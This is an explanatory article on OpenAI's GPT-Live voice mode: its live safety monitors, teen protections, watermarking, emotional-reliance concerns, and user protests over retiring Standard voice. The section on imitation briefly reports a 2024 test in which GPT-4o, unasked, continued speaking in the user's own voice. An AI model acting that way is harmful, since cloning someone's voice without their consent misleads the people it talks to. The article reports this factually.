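A text service can hold back an answer until it has checked the whole thing. In a live call, the user hears the beginning of a sentence before the model has produced the end, so the checks have to run during the conversation. OpenAI's system checks both what the user says and what GPT-Live generates. If it detects a possible problem, it can:

- steer GPT-Live toward a safer answer or interrupt it
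- play a spoken safety message
- show support resources as text
- end the call, in higher-risk cases.

For voice conversations about self-harm, OpenAI adapted the support process it uses in text chats, including help from expert-vetted crisis lines. What the user hears matters because they may not be looking at the screen. According to OpenAI's help article, a call can continue while the phone is locked, and Voice also works through Apple CarPlay.

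Ending a call is the hardest of these measures to get right. It stops a dangerous answer, but it can also cut off someone in distress who was getting useful help. If calls end too readily, people might also learn to avoid saying how they feel. The system card doesn't report how often the safeguards miss a problem or are triggered when nothing is wrong.

For biological and chemical risks, automated monitors can also interrupt and end a call. OpenAI may make the service worse for people who repeatedly try to misuse it and can take action against individual users.

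After a GPT-Live conversation, OpenAI applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement as it does for its text models. That system may be under strain, since Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that handles millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. The article is about ChatGPT generally, but rapid growth in voice use would add to the reviewers' work unless OpenAI hired more people or automated more of it.

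### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI trained GPT-Live to behave in age-appropriate ways with teenagers. If parents have linked their account to their teenager's, they can turn Voice off through Parental Controls, and OpenAI may notify them in higher-risk situations if their teenager shows signs of self-harm or suicidal intent.

The July system card has no separate scores for users under 18, although the red teamers tested childlike voices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October system card for its text models, has a section on safe answers for users under 18, along with mental health tests that simulate difficult users. Those results may be relevant to questions that GPT-Live delegates, but not to what it says by itself.

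In October, the child safety group Common Sense Media criticized OpenAI's wider protections for young people, rating ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). The group found guardrails that did not work as promised (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026).

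The rating covers ChatGPT for Teens as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about Live. It is still a reason for parents not to rely solely on OpenAI's description of the safeguards. Parents who are unsure can turn off Voice and keep text chat, though the criticism was not limited to Voice.

### Preventing GPT-Live from imitating people

A model that generates sound directly can copy a voice it has just heard. OpenAI discovered this in 2024 while testing GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* recounts a test in which the model shouted "No!" and then, without being asked, continued in an imitation of the user's voice. Background noise in the recording seems to have contributed. OpenAI said such cases were rare.

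This mistake can't happen in Standard, because the user's recording never reaches the model that reads the answer aloud. OpenAI responded by allowing only its preset voices in Advanced. GPT-Live in ChatGPT also uses a fixed set of voices, with safeguards against imitating a real person.

The rules are different for outside developers because OpenAI offers custom voices in the API version of GPT-Live-1. An unfamiliar voice on a company's phone line could therefore be GPT-Live.

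On July 31, OpenAI began adding a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, to supported audio from ChatGPT Voice and the API. Anyone can upload a suspicious audio file to OpenAI's public verification tool. This can help identify a fake recording afterward, but it offers little protection to someone deciding during a phone call whether to trust the speaker. A recording with no watermark could also still be fake, because another company's model could have generated it.

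### Why voice raises the question of emotional reliance

People hear much of what someone feels in the timing and tone of their voice. GPT-Live can answer softly, laugh, or murmur "mhmm" while the user describes a bad day, so it can sound like someone listening in a way that an equally kind typed reply can't. People can also talk when typing is awkward, such as on a drive home or during a sleepless night, so they may turn to voice more often.

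OpenAI identified the concern before Advanced reached most users. Its *GPT-4o System Card*, which focuses on speech, has a section on emotional reliance and anthropomorphization, the tendency to treat a machine as human. *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* (2024) quotes OpenAI's observation that some early testers used language "that might indicate forming connections with the model".

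That was a reason to investigate further, but it was not evidence of harm. People can feel warmly toward a voice without it harming their sleep or friendships. Long calls or conversations about personal subjects are not enough to show reliance.

Many people discuss personal matters with chatbots. The Deep View's *Why the latest ChatGPT Voice feels more human*, a newsletter issue published around GPT-Live's launch, mentions an Oxford study of people who seek relationship advice and emotional support from AI, with a headline figure of 38%. The figure covers chatbots in general rather than voice, and people who ask for advice don't necessarily depend on it.

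OpenAI's safety scores can't settle the matter either. Its emotional reliance test for text models checks whether an answer breaks the company's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. If a user says they no longer need their friends because they have ChatGPT, an answer that encourages this would presumably fail. But the test doesn't measure the effect on users, who could come to rely on a voice simply because it is patient and always available, even if every answer passes.

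### Whether a more humanlike voice does more harm than good

OpenAI's raters found GPT-Live more pleasant to talk to than Advanced, which is its main selling point but could also deepen users' reliance on it. Voice use has grown quickly since the launch. The long pauses and clumsy interruptions of the older modes were irritating, but they may also have reminded people that they were talking to software. If GPT-Live removes those reminders, some people who are already lonely may spend more time with it and less with other people. This is plausible, but neither the usage figures nor the safety scores show that it has happened.

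Many people who talk to ChatGPT about their problems would do so in any voice mode, and they are better off getting safe answers. On generated prompts about self-harm, Advanced failed 28% of the time and GPT-Live-1 failed 2% of the time. For someone in a crisis, that improvement could matter far more than slightly stronger attachment to the voice. The improvement would be a weaker reason for retiring Standard, which gets its answers from a text model with its own safety training.

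Both arguments could be right, because one is about habits that form over months and the other is about individual answers. Total harm also depends on how much people use the product. If the number of sensitive conversations doubles, OpenAI has to halve the rate of harmful answers to keep the total number of harmful answers the same. GPT-Live probably meets that standard for self-harm, where failures fell by more than half in both sets of tests. The results are much less reassuring about emotional reliance.

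Complaints about the retirement are a poor guide to who is at risk. Someone may want to keep Standard because it reads out full answers, or because Live's interruptions annoy them. Someone who relies on ChatGPT too heavily may be delighted with Live and not complain.

### What OpenAI promised to monitor

When OpenAI launched GPT-Live, it said it was introducing longer-term measurement and monitoring of emotional reliance. This would build on its earlier research into emotional wellbeing and the use of ChatGPT for emotional purposes. OpenAI planned to use any patterns it found to improve how GPT-Live responds in sensitive conversations. It didn't commit to publishing the results.

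OpenAI has published measurements of this kind for a text model, GPT-5.1, whose November 2025 system card included early figures from live use on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI said such figures can show how common a problem is and whether users' behavior is changing, while its other tests focus on conversations close to the worst case.

The same measurements for GPT-Live would be more useful than another set of scores on difficult prompts, especially if OpenAI separated voice from text and followed the same users over time. Comparing people who move from Standard or Advanced in December with those who already use Live could show whether the switch changes how much they talk to ChatGPT. But those who move in December will be a self-selected group, so the fairest comparison would be with their own earlier habits.

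## Why some users object, and the retirement OpenAI cancelled in 2025

Many of the complaints about losing Standard are older than GPT-Live. Users first made them in August 2025, when OpenAI planned to replace Standard with Advanced. OpenAI dropped that plan on the day it was due to take effect. Some also apply to Live, but others were about faults in Advanced that Live has partly or largely fixed.

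### The plan OpenAI dropped in September 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI gave everyone access to Advanced and raised its time limits from minutes to hours a day for free users and to nearly unlimited for Plus subscribers. It also announced that it would retire Standard after 30 days. TechIssuesToday reported that a notice in the app gave the date as September 9, and that threads on two Reddit forums soon filled with comments calling the decision a mistake.

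On August 7, a user started a Change.org petition, *Keep ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode*, which had 4,204 signatures by May 2026. People also protested on OpenAI's community forum, in the thread *Advanced voice versus standard voice*. One subscriber, who paid $200 a month, threatened to leave. Another had already cancelled but offered to come back if OpenAI kept Arbor, one of the nine voices. When someone emailed the thread to OpenAI, an AI support agent promised to pass the feedback on but could not guarantee any change.

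Another thread, *Standard Voice retirement will break workflows for Pro users*, was more practical. The user who started it wanted a "Plain Mode" that would speak the text model's answer unchanged, support for custom GPT actions in voice conversations, and accurate transcription. Hours before the deadline, one participant urged others to contact a journalist at The Guardian.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then announced on X that Standard would stay available while OpenAI addressed some of the feedback in Advanced. He wrote that OpenAI had heard that Standard was "special to many" and wanted to get the transition right.

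September 9 is the better date for this announcement. TechRadar dates Turley's post to September 9 and InternetUA to September 10, probably because of time zones. The user who wrote the forum post *Standard Voice Is the Gold Standard* found the notice in the app at 7:20 a.m. on September 10. The post's spelling and a reference to BBC radio suggest that the user was in Britain, in which case it was still 11:20 p.m. on September 9 in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

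OpenAI had only postponed the retirement, and users on both sides of the debate understood this. The organizer of a follow-up petition, *Keep ChatGPT’s Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Original Voices PERMANENT*, argued that "pausing is not enough". The petition had 663 signatures by June 2026, about a sixth as many as the first. A forum user who expected OpenAI to eventually retire Standard advised others to stop defending it and push for improvements to Advanced instead, including steadier pacing, longer answers and a better memory.

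### How GPT-4o came back and then left

Voice users had good reason to think complaints would work, because OpenAI had just reversed a similar decision about a text model. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI had allowed no transition period. He quoted a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and emotional nuance, and who found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt that work.

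OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the next day that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. By August 12 it was back for all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced in a blog post that it would remove GPT-4o on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said that users had wanted more time and preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that it had since given newer models more personality and added controls for tone. It also reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

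That 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The estimate assumes 100 million daily users, which looks low for a service that had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Only paying users could select GPT-4o, so if OpenAI included free users when it calculated the percentage, the share among subscribers was higher than 0.1%.

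GPT-4o's supporters protested again. They sent thousands of chat messages during Altman's appearance on a live podcast, and some tried to recreate the model through OpenAI's API. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. It gave an extension only to organizations, which could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until April 3.

| | GPT-4o | Standard voice |
|---|---|---|
| Original removal date | August 7, 2025 | September 9, 2025 |
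| Original notice | None | About a month |
| OpenAI changes its mind | August 8, 2025 | September 9, 2025 |
| Final notice | 15 days | 31 days |
| OpenAI's usage figure | 0.1% of users still chose it each day | "Virtually everyone" who uses voice already uses GPT-Live |
| Final removal date | February 13, 2026 | December 11, 2026, as planned |

In both cases, OpenAI made a newer option the default, kept the old one for a while, and cited the old one's low use when it announced the final retirement. Low use is a fair reason to stop maintaining a product, but it is a poor measure of how much the remaining users would lose.

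OpenAI had made more progress on the replacement for GPT-4o than on Live. It said in January that the improvements GPT-4o's users had asked for were "now in place". In November it was still working on deeper answers in Live, although short answers were one of the main complaints in 2025.

### What users said in November 2026

TechRadar reported on November 11 that users had complained on Reddit and X about the new retirement. One wrote, "I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me". The article describes users unhappy about losing either mode, but the organized campaign is about Standard.

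A business owner and Pro subscriber runs that campaign and founded r/ChatGPTStandardVoice, a Reddit community with more than 1,100 members. In a new petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), the founder asks OpenAI to offer Standard alongside Live on phones, the web and desktop computers, with all nine voices in their original form. The petition includes no request for OpenAI to keep Advanced or stop developing Live.

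The petition's arguments are about detailed answers, consistent pacing, clear turn-taking, familiar voices, established routines and accessibility. The founder also warns that some members help choose AI products for their employers, so annoying a single subscriber could cost OpenAI a much larger contract. This is possible, but the petition names no company that has changed its plans.

The campaign also advises supporters not to describe ChatGPT as a romantic partner or their only companion, claim that they cannot cope without a particular voice, or use threats of self-harm to persuade OpenAI. The founder reasons that such messages would turn the discussion toward AI safety and away from the product.

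This is sensible advice for a campaign, but it makes the public complaints harder to interpret. Emotional attachment was a prominent theme in 2025 forum threads. If it is less visible now, supporters may still feel it but be following the guidelines.

The community has 1,100 members, which fits TechRadar's description of the group as small but vocal. Its size is a poor estimate of how many people will miss the older modes, since most users of any product never join a campaign about it.

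### Which complaints apply to Live

The complaints of 2025 compared Standard with Advanced, so they can't simply be carried over to a system with a different design.

| Complaint | Does it apply to Live? |
|---|---|
| Answers are shallow or inaccurate | Less than to Advanced, because a text model helps with harder questions |
| ChatGPT doesn't read out the full written answer | Yes |
| The voice assistant doesn't know what ChatGPT has remembered | Partly; Live can use memory, but OpenAI is still improving continuity |
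| Familiar voices sound different | Yes, though how much this matters is a question of taste |
| Voice can't connect to outside services | Mostly no, because Live supports plugins |
| ChatGPT cuts off people who speak slowly | Probably less often than with Advanced |
| ChatGPT murmurs or laughs while the user is talking | Yes, and this is new with Live |

### Fuller answers and memory

In 2025, a forum user suspected that Advanced ran ChatGPT's real answer through a "preprocessor" that removed meaning and nuance. The user was mistaken, because Advanced had no fuller answer to shorten. The description fits Live better, since Live paraphrases the background model's answers.

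The complaint therefore applies more to Live than to the system that prompted it, at least for delegated questions. Live's paraphrase should usually be more accurate than anything Advanced could have produced alone. That will satisfy people who mainly wanted correct answers, but not those who want to hear a long explanation in full while washing the dishes.

OpenAI has not added the "Plain Mode" that forum users requested, though it seems technically possible. Developers who use GPT-Live can already have their apps play an exact recording when the wording matters. ChatGPT could perhaps do something similar with a written answer, but the user would then mostly listen for long stretches.

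Some users also objected to how Advanced handled memory. One subscriber liked to have ChatGPT tell a friend why the subscriber was awesome. Standard mentioned the subscriber's work and personality, while Advanced said it didn't know this person. In *Cove's voice*, a forum petition from before the September deadline, a user asked OpenAI to preserve Standard's memory across conversations and its depth of reasoning.

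OpenAI's help article says Live can use memory, so Charlie might now pass the test. But the article doesn't say how much of a user's history Live takes into account, and OpenAI lists continuity between conversations among the things it still wants to improve. Anyone who depends on this continuity could ask both modes a few questions about past conversations before December 11.

### The sound of the voices

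Some users care more about the personality ChatGPT's voice conveys than about what it says. A Reddit user quoted by TechRadar in 2025 had listened to the Cove voice for more than a year and valued its calm, neutral tone. To this user, Advanced sounded like an overacting stage performer, and the more it imitated human speech, the more artificial it seemed. Others found Advanced flat, too cheerful or too hurried.

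*Standard Voice Is the Gold Standard*, written by a user, describes Arbor as a character with dramatic timing and a sardonic tone, and compares the change to replacing a favorite audiobook narrator. The user had reason to hear a character in the voice, since OpenAI worked with professional actors on its original voices. A voice can keep its name but change in pace, emphasis and mood when a different model produces it.

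GPT-Live has only remastered versions of Cove, Arbor and the other seven voices. The petitioners want the original voices, not better imitations of them.

In the thread *Advanced voice and Standard voice*, someone suggested keeping the old voice at least in Read Aloud as a compromise. Read Aloud will remain available after the retirement, so people who love a particular voice can check how it sounds there. Even if they like it, they will lose the spoken conversation that went with it.

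### Attachment

Several of the 2025 posts describe a relationship with Standard. One subscriber credited it with helping to end a 15-year nicotine addiction and described grieving over the announcement. Another used it on difficult days after therapy and called it a lifeline. OpenAI's AI support agent, replying to forum users, similarly described Standard as "a trusted companion" for emotional support and daily life.

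These users are upset about losing something specific, so better software does not remove their objection. Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed two clinicians about the similar reaction to GPT-4o. Andrew Gerber, a psychiatrist, is not surprised that people bond with chatbots, since they also grow attached to cars and houses. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, said a friendly chatbot could help some people practice social skills or keep track of their thoughts. For those who depended on it most, losing it could feel like losing a friend.

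Neither was talking about voice modes, but people seem at least as likely to get attached to a familiar voice as to a style of writing. Those who switch to Live keep their chat history and perhaps a voice with the same name, which may soften the change for some people and make Live feel like an imitation to others.

Users' attachment to Standard isn't clearly a reason for or against retiring it. Attachment makes the loss worse, but it is also what OpenAI worries about when it tests for emotional reliance. Keeping Standard for the most attached users would spare them distress now but might deepen their dependence. OpenAI has not given that risk as a reason for the retirement.

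During the GPT-4o episode, Willison relayed a criticism from Casey Fiesler, a professor who had discussed the issue on TikTok. Fiesler's point was that people who already rely on a chatbot for life advice could suffer a sudden loss if a company takes it away without warning. That criticism applies less this time because Standard's users have had a month to prepare.

### Routines and custom GPTs

The most concrete complaints in 2025 came from people who had built voice into their work. The user who started the forum thread *Concern* had connected custom GPTs to Notion (note-taking), Pinecone (a database service) and Xero (accounting), and liked to talk to the GPTs while driving. Those connections used custom actions, which worked in Standard but not in Advanced.

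Live has since gained plugins, so users can again reach outside services by voice, but anyone who relied on custom actions has to rebuild them. The result may not be fully hands-free, because approving a plugin action takes a tap on the screen, which a driver should not do while the car is moving. Questions that only look something up may not need approval.

Keeping Standard would not be enough to keep these workflows running, because custom GPTs are due to close on the same day. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* directs people to plugins for new workflows. These users have to rebuild their tools and get used to a new way of talking to them at the same time, which is harder than making either change alone.

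A self-built replacement now costs less to run. A participant in the 2025 workflow thread estimated that a similar voice app based on gpt-realtime, then OpenAI's voice model for developers, would cost about 30 cents a minute, or $18 an hour. GPT-Live-1 costs 5 cents a minute in the API, or $3 an hour, plus the cost of the background model. Building the app still requires a programmer, and it would reproduce Live rather than Standard.

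A programmer could also rebuild Standard's chain of three models, much as some GPT-4o users tried to preserve their favorite model. But OpenAI is withdrawing some of the older parts. In October, Snell (2026), in *OpenAI silences familiar voices*, described an email in which OpenAI said it was deprecating several older audio models in its API. Developers can use other speech models, but those may not include the voice a user wants to keep. In 2025, someone in the *Cove's voice* thread asked why that voice wasn't available in the API.

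### Pace, interruptions and accessibility

According to TechIssuesToday, users in 2025 complained mainly about speed and flow. They found Standard snappy, and Advanced theatrical and often slower. But when Agora timed the modes in July 2026, Standard took about five seconds to reply and Advanced about 1.3. The users may have meant the time it took to get a useful answer, since they also complained of having to interrupt Advanced and repeat themselves.

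For some people, Standard's slow rhythm is an advantage because they know ChatGPT will stay quiet until they finish and then give its whole answer. They can be less sure of that with Live. The November petition argues that predictable turn-taking matters especially to people who rely on speech, but it doesn't name any particular disabilities.

An earlier and more specific petition, *Ensure Accessibility in OpenAI's Voice Interface*, was started by a disabled user who talks to ChatGPT when too weak to type. The newer interface, with its animated orb, didn't show this person's words on the screen and interrupted when their speech was slow or broken. The petition attracted only 98 signatures, but an accessibility problem may be severe even if it affects few people.

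Both faults should be less serious in Live, which interrupted students of the language-learning company Speak much less often than earlier systems did. But learners' hesitations differ from speech affected by illness, and OpenAI hasn't published results for disabled speakers.

Live also shows ChatGPT's replies as text during the call. OpenAI doesn't promise this for the user's own words in its help article, but its engineers' description of the chat window suggests that they appear too. Someone who needs to check what ChatGPT heard should test this in advance.

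Standard also helps people who find long texts tiring to read. One forum user called it a hands-free version of Read Aloud. Dictation and Read Aloud need a working hand and some attention to the screen, and Live probably gives a shorter answer. No remaining option in ChatGPT offers both the full text and hands-free use. This seems the hardest objection for OpenAI to answer with its current product.

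### How OpenAI has replied

OpenAI acknowledges that some people have grown used to how the older voices respond, according to 日本時事新聞, and has published a guide to coping with changes between models. It has not offered to keep Standard for those who want it.

Instead, OpenAI promises to improve Live. Sunny K S lists fuller answers, context that carries over between conversations, and better adaptation to the user's preferences. McNeal reports that OpenAI also plans to bring the features of Standard and Advanced to GPT-Live. These plans directly address the complaints about depth and memory. Personalization might also help people who dislike Live's murmuring or want a particular manner of speaking, but OpenAI hasn't explained what the personalization will include.

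In 2025, OpenAI said it would keep Standard while it worked on users' feedback about the replacement. This time, it will remove Standard first and continue improving GPT-Live afterward. It has given no date for the deeper answers that many of these users want most.

By December 6, OpenAI did not appear to have announced any delay or exception for Standard. That doesn't rule out another reprieve, because the one in 2025 came on deadline day. OpenAI also still reverses other decisions. In its October 29 release notes, it cancelled a cut to some $200 subscribers' allowance for Work and Codex that it had announced a month before.

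OpenAI is nevertheless unlikely to reprieve Standard a second time. In 2025, the only alternative was Advanced, which many of Standard's users had tried and disliked. OpenAI now has a newer system that nearly all voice users have already adopted, and it did not reverse its decision when it was in a similar position with GPT-4o in February.
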